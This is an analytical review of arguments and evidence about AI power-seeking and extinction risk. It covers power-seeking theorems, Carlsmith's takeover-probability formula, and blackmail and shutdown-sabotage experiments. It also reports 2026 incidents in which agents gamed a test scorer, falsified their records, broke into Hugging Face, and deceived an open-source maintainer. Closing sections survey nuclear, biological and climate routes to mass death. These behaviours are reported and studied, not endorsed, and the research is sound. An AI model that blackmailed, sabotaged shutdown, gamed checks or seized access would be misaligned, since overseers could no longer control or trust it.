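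The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system with a misspecified goal. People ask it to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and within weeks it has given every living person tumours, because that is the fastest way to test its drugs.

Thorstad accepts that both problems happen and that developers will miss some cases, but he argues that the known examples are far too mild to support a forecast of catastrophe. A system that gave slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. The forecast requires showing that training will produce systems that give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or enough weight to some other goal to outweigh that harm. He also notes that many of the examples come from very simple systems. A program trained only on keys and chests may learn to hoard keys and ignore the chests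 it was supposed to open, but any current language model can explain why that is a mistake.

Thorstad put Russell's case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best. He told it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad thinks that systems with this much moral understanding are much less likely to exploit a badly worded instruction. In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he calls the opposite assumption the "wise fool" problem. On that assumption, a machine would be wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to grasp the reasons against doing so.

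This is a good reply to the worry about a superintelligence that takes every instruction literally, but it is weaker against the broader worry. Understanding a moral reason is different from acting on it, and a con artist, for example, usually understands honesty very well. Thorstad draws the same distinction and says that people who expect machines to lack moral motivation must argue for that claim. But the conversation with GPT-4o isn't much evidence that machines will have moral motivation, since a system with bad goals and some cunning would give the same answer. Thorstad concedes that a system aiming to disempower humanity would hardly announce its plans.

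His point about simple systems is also a little dated, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were not simple. Still, breaking into a company's computers is far from trying to disempower humanity.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Some researchers have tried to formalize instrumental convergence mathematically. The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). It models an agent's world as a finite set of states, with actions that move the agent from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. An optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time, though later rewards may count for less.

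"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as an agent's average ability to achieve different goals from that state. To calculate it, you draw many reward functions at random, find the highest total reward the agent could earn under each, and take the average. The calculation excludes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can't control, and rescales the result so that it doesn't grow without limit as the agent gives more weight to distant rewards.

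Suppose, for example, that an agent must choose between two paths. One leads to shutdown, and the other leads to a hall with five doors, each opening into a room that the agent can never leave. The agent cares only about where it ends up, and each of the six end states gets a random reward between 0 and 1. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best in 1 case in 6 and the agent should go to the hall in the other 5. The power of the shutdown state is 1/2, the average of one random number between 0 and 1. The power of the hall is 5/6, the average of the highest of five such numbers.

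The same result holds without random numbers. Any six different rewards can be assigned to the six end states in 720 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in 120 of them, again 1 in 6. Turner and colleagues prove something similar for a large class of environments. If one action leads to a region that contains a copy of everything available through another action, plus more, then at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the larger region as favour the smaller one. The proof requires some technical conditions, mainly that the agent can't reach either region by a different route. Many models represent shutdown as a single state with no way out, so in those models most reward functions favour avoiding it.

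Turner and colleagues' theorem concerns optimal policies, and they leave it to future work to extend the theory to the policies that real systems learn. They make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking could become plausible. They do conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

Even within the mathematics, the action that leads to more power is not always the one more likely to be optimal. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes an example in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The first action is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions, while the second is optimal for two-thirds.

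### Dreamland, and the trouble with counting goals

Thorstad attacks the theorem's use of counting with an example he calls Dreamland. In a simplified version, we replace the shutdown state at the fork with ten states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can choose any of the ten but can never leave Dreamland. Ten of the fifteen end states are now in Dreamland, so if each end state gets its own random reward, the best one is there two-thirds of the time. By the reasoning that made agents avoid shutdown, most agents should now choose Dreamland.

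If this conclusion is right, developers could make AI systems safer very easily by giving each one a Dreamland to retire to. Most people will object that a sensible agent would see the ten states as practically the same and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy with this objection. But if all ten states share one reward, Dreamland is best in only 1 case in 6, just as shutdown was. The answer changed because we described the same harmless outcome differently, even though the agent's psychology stayed the same.

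Even if this objection is right, an agent with a long task still has a reason to resist being switched off, because it couldn't then finish the task. People knew this before anyone proved a theorem. The theorem was supposed to show how common such resistance would be, and Dreamland is a good reason to doubt that counting states can show that.

Thorstad's more important criticism is that we can learn little about which goals training will produce by counting the possible goals. Suppose he can either help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, most ways of assigning the values would favour a crime. It doesn't follow that he is lucky to be law-abiding, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random. Similarly, developers choose the training data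 and which behaviour to reward. Thorstad complains in his 2024 paper that the theorems assume almost nothing about these choices, and so can show at most that developers should apply some judgement.

Carlsmith credits the researcher Ben Garfinkel with another version of this point. Most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but that is no reason to think that the car outside your house won't start. You can expect it to start because car makers know how to put the parts together and can check the result. AI developers have much less of either advantage. Training clearly selects strongly for something, but whether it selects strongly enough for goals that stay safe in new situations is, as Carlsmith says, an open empirical question, and neither the theorem nor Thorstad's example of the old lady can settle it.

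### Which choices do random goals favour?

Gallow grants Bostrom's side the assumption that Thorstad disputes. He supposes that we build a superintelligent agent, which he calls Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. She is perfectly rational and chooses whatever has the highest expected value by her own standards. He then asks which of her choices we could predict with better than even odds.

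If she has only two options, we can't predict her choice, because with random desires she is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more, she is somewhat more likely to choose an option whose results are predictable. An option that could lead to many outcomes is worth roughly the average of their values, which is rarely extreme, so an option with one certain outcome is more often the best or the worst available. In Gallow's illustration with three options, the chances of her choosing each are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent, so the effect can be modest.

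Sia also tends to choose paths that leave her more choices later. Suppose she is offered ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, the first has only a 1 in 10 chance of being it, so she will usually wait. This resembles the result of Turner and colleagues. But Gallow shows that this tendency isn't a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. More of the possible plans begin with playing than with stopping, so if she picks a plan at the start and sticks to it, she will probably play.

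Finally, she will often prefer to keep her present desires. Suppose she can either keep her desires and choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that would make her take the first prize. Keeping her desires leaves two possible outcomes open to her, and changing them leaves one. If the three outcomes get independent random values from the same range, keeping her desires is best in 2 cases out of 3. Gallow finds this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, and it matters because people might need to change a faulty system's goals. But *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, argues that rationality about means and ends doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

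Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". If you ask people to pick a number up to a billion, they are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either. It is also not obvious that any of Sia's biases would lead her to get rid of humans. Humans might get in the way of what she wants, but without them she might also have fewer choices, because other agents keep giving her decisions to make.

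These results undermine the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome for a superintelligence with random goals. They are less informative about the systems people will build. Bales and colleagues point out that safety depends on the goals future systems have, so Gallow's assumption of random desires is open to the same criticism as the arguments he attacks. He also assumes that the value of each possible future is independent of the others, whereas most agents we know of value similar futures similarly. An agent that wants more paperclips, for example, will usually prefer a future with more factories to the same future with fewer.

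The biases Gallow describes can also conflict. Investing in technology early might open up many new plans, which would favour investing, but those plans might be less predictable, which would count against it. When commenters on a draft raised a case like this, Gallow replied that he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

### When would a takeover be worth attempting?

Bales and colleagues advise readers to treat the arguments for worry as aiming to show that the danger is plausible rather than very probable. Judged by that standard, the arguments suffer only limited damage from much of the criticism. It is still plausible that training will give some capable system a goal its developers didn't intend, that power would help it achieve that goal, and that any scruples it had would be too weak to stop it from seeking power. Critics have shown that there are no good grounds for calling this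 the default outcome, but they haven't shown that it is very unlikely.

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith has since tried to say more exactly when a system would seek power, focusing on the extreme case of an attempt to take over the world. The system would have to make plans, stick to them, and include takeovers among the plans it considers. It would also need to care about some result in the world, over a long enough period for power to be useful. A system that only wants coffee within five minutes has no use for a takeover that takes longer. Carlsmith thinks developers will build systems that meet most of these conditions because good assistants need the same abilities. But a system trained on year-long tasks might not care about anything beyond the year, which he calls a weak point in the classic argument.

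A takeover also has to be worth the risk. Carlsmith's framework compares a system's best takeover plan with its best peaceful alternative. The main comparison fits into a short formula. Let S be the value to the system of a successful takeover, after subtracting whatever it dislikes about the things it would have to do on the way. Let F be the value of a failed attempt and B the value of the best peaceful alternative. If S is greater than F, an attempt is rational when the probability of success, p, satisfies

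p > (B − F) / (S − F)

Bostrom imagined a system with the goal of making at least one paperclip, which takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Suppose the system is already 99.9 per cent sure that the paperclip exists, a successful takeover would make it completely sure, and a failed attempt would mean losing the paperclip. A takeover then makes sense only if its chance of success is above 99.9 per cent. Now suppose another system has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and expects to make a million by peaceful means, a billion after a successful takeover and none after a failed one. That system should attempt a takeover if its chance of success is above 0.1 per cent.

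Carlsmith concludes that the classic argument depends heavily on an assumption, which its supporters don't always state, that some AI systems will be able to take over very easily and in many different ways. If a system is almost certain to succeed, it hardly needs to consider failure, and even a slight preference for power is enough for it to try. Training it never to lie or kill might not prevent this, because it could look for a route that didn't meet its own definition of lying or killing. But if it could succeed only by hacking data centres or deceiving people, developers would have fewer routes to block, and fairly crude training against such behaviour might be enough to stop it. Carlsmith admits that he gave these trade-offs too little attention in his 2021 report.

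Two commenters on his essay reach different answers, largely because they disagree about B. One expects an AI system's values to overlap so little with ours that the best peaceful alternative would be worth almost nothing to it. On this view, even a small chance of success would justify an attempt to seize power, and a system too weak to try would choose plans that looked harmless while slowly improving its position. The other thinks peaceful alternatives would be attractive even to a system that didn't share our values. If it wanted paperclips, for example, it could sell its labour, grow rich legally and buy an enormous number of them, whereas a war would be expensive and would set both people and other AI systems against it. He adds that people already live among others with different values, and violent attempts to seize everything are rare.

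The second commenter makes a good case against a sudden, violent takeover by a system that faces rivals of similar strength. Human experience is less reassuring about a system with no serious rivals, because no human has ever been in that position. The commenter concedes that his argument doesn't cover a gradual, voluntary handover.

Developers have some influence over each term in the formula. Monitoring and good computer security lower the chance that a takeover would succeed, and training can make a system averse to the steps a takeover would require. Carlsmith suggests that people could also make the peaceful alternative more satisfying for the system, and may have moral reasons to do so. He hopes that systems too weak to take over easily can help with safety research before stronger ones arrive. But developers can't directly observe how much a system values any of these outcomes, and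 they would be relying on its help when it might have reasons to mislead them.

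## What have real AI systems done that bears on the question?

A system's behaviour gives some evidence of its goals. Some of this evidence comes from experiments that put a model in an invented situation to see whether it will deceive, blackmail or resist shutdown. The rest comes from incidents disclosed in the summer of 2026, in which AI agents attacked real organisations during tests of their hacking skills.

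### Blackmail and shutdown in invented settings

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright and colleagues, tested 16 models from several companies, including Anthropic, which published the work. In the best-known scenario, a model handles email at a fictional firm and has a harmless-sounding goal, such as strengthening American industry. It reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent. In a more extreme version, the executive is trapped in a room where he will die without help, and the model can cancel the alert to the emergency services. Most models cancelled it in at least some runs.

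The rates are so high partly because Lynch and colleagues built the scenarios to leave few other ways of protecting the goal. Instructions not to endanger people or exploit personal information made blackmail much rarer but didn't eliminate it. In another variation, Claude Opus 4 first had to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was a test. The comparison isn't a clean experiment, since the model sorted the runs itself, but it suggests that a model that recognises a test may look much safer than it is.

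Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a non-profit, studied a simpler conflict in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave models a series of easy mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown so that they could finish, even when they were told not to interfere, and in some conditions did so in up to 97 per cent of runs. Models sabotaged the shutdown less often when the instruction to allow it was clearer, and more often when the wording mentioned the model's own survival.

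The models disobeyed more often when the instruction was in the system prompt, even though they are supposed to give instructions there the most weight. A desire to survive wouldn't obviously depend on where an instruction appeared. The behaviour looks more like a habit of removing obstacles to a task, which training on difficult tasks could easily reward. An operator trying to turn the system off would have the same problem in either case.

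Bengio and colleagues warn that behaviour in experiments may not carry over to real use. They also report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model might behave worse in an experiment than in real use because it treats the scenario as fiction and acts out the villain's role, or better because it has recognised the test. It is hard to tell from experiments with fictional victims which effect is larger, so cases with real victims are especially informative.

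### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a practice target through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. The fullest outside account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 records of individual agents' runs, including each agent's chain of thought (the text a model writes while working out what to do next).

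ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible because the targets can't be broken into through the specified weakness. Agents with such tasks began looking for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another. Within a week, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face.

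Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face because they hoped to find clues there about how to fool the test's automatic scorer. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without breaking into anything. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI had never switched that check on. METR had software classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and it classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it.

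The agents' conduct fits some parts of the theory of instrumental convergence better than others. Although their tasks varied widely, 66 of the 100 agents were interested in passwords or shared computing resources, which are useful for almost any task. Some eventually gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's infrastructure. Self-preservation was much less evident. Many agents volunteered for experiments that could end their runs or ruin their chances of passing, because the results might help the others. One that still had a large budget hesitated and then wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

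This willingness to help counts against the hope that AI systems will keep one another in check. The attackers came from two models, although one supplied about 95 per cent of them. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined in. A researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why so many joined. If so, developers might be able to train this behaviour out, but that would make the agents less useful to companies, which want agents that work well in teams.

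The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part, another could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's machines but didn't, and a third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it would have been manipulative. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. "Task impossible, peers doing it," one reasoned, and carried on. METR found that only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. The July agents could state the objection to what they were doing and still did it, which supports the earlier doubt about GPT-4o's sensible answer on giving people tumours.

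METR found much less evidence that the agents meant to deceive people. The agents put a lot of work into falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the records contained false entries. All the false entries METR found were small trials, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the scorer. The clearest attempts to mislead humans were acts such as giving a harmful code change an innocent description. These findings are less certain than the basic facts of the attack, because the records were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of them. Those AI readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in, and METR acknowledges that it might not have noticed if they had lied.

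Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour first appeared in May and that OpenAI concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

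### Two more tests that reached real people

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor that ran the tests. However, the models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access and that everything around them was a simulation.

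The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that it was attacking a real company and kept going, in two cases after deciding that the company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it. It had reasoned early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

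Anthropic sees the last case as a hopeful sign that newer models behave better, but warns that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison. The review's total of 141,006 runs includes every run in which a model could have reached the internet, and most of those may never have presented it with a real target, so it would be a mistake to treat 6 in 141,006 as the rate at which Claude misbehaves. It would be more relevant to know how often models stop after realising that a target is real, but there are only a handful of cases to judge from.

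In late July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also found that models had acted outside the scope of one of its own tests. It had run a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, with internet access deliberately allowed and the companies' filters against hacking switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, then posed as several invented people to press one of them to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

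Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. The agents in the July cases had deceived only a scorer. This agent was likewise trying only to solve its challenge, but a person was an obstacle to doing so.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The difference between the models is probably less informative than it looks, because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions belonged to one line of activity, and one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

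### How much was the fault of the tests?

The people who designed these tests made mistakes that encouraged the behaviour. ExploitGym set impossible tasks, and Anthropic gave its models false instructions. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to think it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The developers' usual protections were also missing. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack, and Anthropic says its own guardrails would have blocked what its models did. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

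These mistakes are a good reason not to assume that ordinary users' agents often behave like this, but they don't explain as well why these agents went so far once they had started. AISI found that in some runs an agent went out of bounds even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. Real workplaces also contain impossible assignments, wrong instructions and computers with too much access, and an employee who robbed a supplier to meet an impossible deadline would still be responsible, even if the boss had set the deadline by mistake.

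Some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off how powerful the new models were, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The companies do have an interest in giving that impression. But the theory doesn't fit AISI, which sells no models, or METR, which took no payment from OpenAI and saw the agents' records for itself. Intruding into several companies' systems would also be a strange way to advertise.

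### Can developers train the behaviour away?

The most encouraging evidence of the summer came from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which tested whether AI agents could do some of the work of making other models safer. The study covered ten known faults, including deception, power-seeking and flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, all of which researchers can already measure with standard tests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour and used the score to plan the next attempt. They repeated this cycle for up to two days.

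The best methods reduced all ten faults. Chen and colleagues also measured each fault with a test the agents had never seen, to check that the models hadn't just learned to pass particular tests. Models trained with the leading method did better than the untrained model on all ten of these new tests. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger and, in almost every case, in conversations where another AI system tried to provoke the bad behaviour. Before accepting a method, the researchers checked that it hadn't significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

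Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven faults that people worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was lopsided, since the agents could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts and the people couldn't revise their ideas. The result is stronger evidence that this kind of work is cheap to automate than that the agents had better ideas.

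Most of the repaired models were tiny by current standards, but one trial was closer to commercial practice. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training examples for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its usual safety training. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 examples. After this training, the early version scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. If a weaker model can usually correct a stronger one with this little time and data, developers may be able to advance safety work as fast as capabilities.

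The method depends on having a test for the fault. Before July, few people would have thought to write a test for a thousand agents conspiring to deceive a scorer. Chen and colleagues say that some dangerous faults may appear only during work that lasts for days, where each attempted fix would be slow and expensive. They also didn't check whether their improvements would survive further training on other tasks, which matters because such training may teach agents to be so persistent.

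The automated researchers sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 proposed methods, or 2.4 per cent. In most of the 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 was among the methods the study reported. But the agents made little effort to escape detection, and a team whose agents tried harder might not be able to trust its own results.

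### Early cases of the predicted behaviour, or faults confined to a task?

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the July investigators, writing in a personal capacity, calls the break-in a major warning shot that might be the last. On this reading, the incidents are early cases of what theorists had predicted. Without being asked to, systems with ordinary goals gathered resources they hadn't been given, broke rules they understood and worked around the people in charge. More capable systems that behave the same way could do far more damage.

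Others think the faults were confined to the agents' tasks. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the intruding agent "wasn't trying to break things" and moved with some caution. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals of their own, and considers its three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. On this view, the agents overstepped while doing assigned work because their instructions were wrong, and the remedy is better instructions, secure access controls and attentive supervision.

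The two readings share most of the facts but differ on whether the lack of any hostility towards people is reassuring. It is only partly reassuring, because the argument for catastrophe requires only that a system seek power for the sake of some other goal, not that it be hostile, and the July agents did seek access for that reason. Better supervision is a sensible remedy on either reading.

The evidence about the agents' ultimate goals favors the second reading. They were mostly trying to pass a test that would end within days, which is too short a time for a takeover to be worthwhile. A slight exception is that some agents passed their findings to others as their own runs were ending, so the project continued after the agents that started it had stopped. But nothing METR found suggests that any agent sought lasting control over anything, let alone over people. METR did not investigate whether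 the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which would be the most useful thing to know.

Official assessments of the larger danger mostly date from before these events. In a pilot report in 2025, Anthropic rated the risk that its models' misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe as very low but not completely negligible. Anthropic has a conflict of interest in assessing its own product, and the rating applied to earlier models. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, but were improving at relevant skills such as working without supervision.

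That verdict came five months before the break-in, and the incidents don't clearly overturn it. People regained control each time. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of raising the alarm, and Hugging Face shut the intruders out on 13 July. OpenAI took longer, and agents were still compromising its internal systems after that date. But none of these agents could stop people from shutting them out. Since February, it has become harder to believe that a system able to do so would refrain merely because it understood that it shouldn't.

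## By what physical means could an AI system kill on that scale?

The agents in the 2026 incidents broke into computers, but killing billions of people would take a physical weapon of some kind. In 2025 researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study of the possible weapons called *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, summarised it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

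Vermeer and two others, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They were sceptical of AI doom and thought humans might be too numerous, adaptable and widely spread to wipe out. They counted only the death of every human as extinction, so a scenario that ended civilisation but left survivors didn't qualify. They also asked only whether an attempt could succeed, not whether an AI system would make one.

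One convincing scenario would refute this hypothesis, but failing to find one wouldn't prove it, especially since the team examined only nuclear weapons, pathogens and changes to the climate. Critics object that a system far more intelligent than the researchers might think of something else. That is possible, and researchers can't assess a weapon that nobody has imagined. But such a weapon would still have to reach people on remote islands and in polar stations, and the known ones give some idea of how hard that is.

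### Nuclear weapons

The world's nine nuclear-armed countries have just over 12,000 warheads. Vermeer's team concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI system launched all of them. People live too far apart for the explosions to reach everyone, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. The worst effect would probably be nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities rises into the upper atmosphere, dims the sun for years and ruins harvests. But the team found that even an attack designed to produce as much smoke as possible would send less ash into the air than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

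*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of possible causes, cites an estimate by Xia and colleagues that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine. Reisner and colleagues expect such wars to produce less soot and do less harm. Either way, there would be mass casualties. On the higher estimate, civilisation would very likely collapse, but up to 3 billion people would survive. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would leave the survivors much less able to cope with any other threat.

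This conclusion depends on the size of today's arsenals, which are far below their peak of over 70,000 warheads in the 1980s. Edward Geist, also of RAND, said on a panel covered by The Debrief that a determined country could probably build an arsenal capable of causing extinction.

Other species would suffer too, because wild plants also need sunlight. The impact that killed the dinosaurs wiped out more than three-quarters of all species. A nuclear war would produce less ash, so it would probably destroy fewer species, but the ash comparison is too rough for us to estimate how many.

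### How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

RAND's researchers considered three ways AI could lead to nuclear war, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). A government could give AI a role in launch decisions, an AI system could deceive officials with propaganda or false data, or it could break into the systems that control the weapons. The first could happen without a rogue system if a government trusted an AI's bad advice.

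Two studies from 2026 tested how language models might behave in that role. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do, then privately chose an action from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announcement. The program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one to simulate accidents.

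Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Both sides made nuclear threats or preparations in 95 per cent of games, but that figure doesn't measure use. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini deliberately chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the accident rule escalated choices that were already extreme. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

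GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne warns that the scenarios also differed, so the deadlines may not explain all of the change. Even so, a model that looked restrained in one set of tests became very aggressive in another, which is a good reason not to trust a single reassuring test.

The second study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much less nuclear use. It put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models, varied the details, and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In scenarios about escalating a crisis, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, although the models chose to threaten nuclear use in 8 to 22 per cent.

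GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so differences between models can't fully explain the gap. One reason is that a game gives a model many chances to escalate. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use on each turn would give a chance of about 28 per cent over a game. That is still well below 64 per cent. The rest of the gap may arise because the models faced an opponent who was also escalating and one side always won.

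The answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and in the escalation scenarios a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of questions. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

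We can't estimate the likelihood of a real war from either study. The tasks were plainly questions or a game, no lives were at stake, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. The studies do show that a model's advice can change with the wording, the deadline or chance, which is a serious fault in an adviser on nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of any decision to use these weapons, but that promise offers less protection than it seems to if those humans get their options and their assessment of the enemy from a model.

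### Engineered disease

A pathogen can spread by itself to places that no missile would target, but it would have to be extremely lethal to cause extinction. If a disease infected all eight billion people and killed 99.99 per cent of them, 800,000 would survive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000, the disease would have to kill all but one person in every two million.

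This calculation is a little too optimistic because the survivors would be scattered. A city of a million people would have about 100 survivors, who would need to find food and one another without working farms or hospitals. But the calculation also assumes that everybody catches the disease, and some communities would cut themselves off as soon as they understood the danger.

Vermeer's team thought that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that was nearly 100 per cent lethal, and that AI could help spread it quickly around the world. The main obstacle to extinction was isolated communities, which the attacker would have to find and kill by other means. The team could neither rule out extinction by this route nor determine whether it was likely. Mass casualties would require far less. Whether AI makes such weapons easier to build is a separate question.

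Disease alone seems rarely to drive a species extinct. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics brought by Europeans killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population of the Americas, but even these left survivors. Infectious disease contributed to only 3.7 per cent of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. However, nobody had designed these diseases to kill as many as possible.

Most other species would be safe from a disease adapted to humans, but not from every conceivable organism. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research towards "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life. They think such bacteria would probably evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. If they are right, a release could threaten many species besides humans.

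### Heating the planet

Ordinary climate change did not meet RAND's standard for an extinction threat, even if AI accelerated it. Vermeer expects people would move to wherever they could still live, including the poles. (Other researchers, such as Kemp and colleagues, argue that the worst cases of climate change are understudied.) But some industrial gases warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. The RAND team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of them would make the whole Earth too hot for humans.

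This is the only one of the three routes that could leave no refuge. A group on a remote island can avoid an infection, and a country far from any target can escape the bombs, but both share everyone else's atmosphere. RAND's researchers called it "a true extinction threat" and a potential refutation of their hypothesis. They hesitated because they couldn't see what AI would contribute. The chemistry is already known, so the hard part is making that much gas without anyone stopping it.

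Making that much gas in secret would be very difficult. It would weigh less than the plastic people make in a year, but plastics are one of the world's largest industries. A secret industry a tenth of that size might need up to ten years, and it would have to hide its factories, its purchases of raw materials and the rising concentration of gas in the air from international monitoring. For now, a secret attempt is therefore much less plausible than it would seem from the physics alone.

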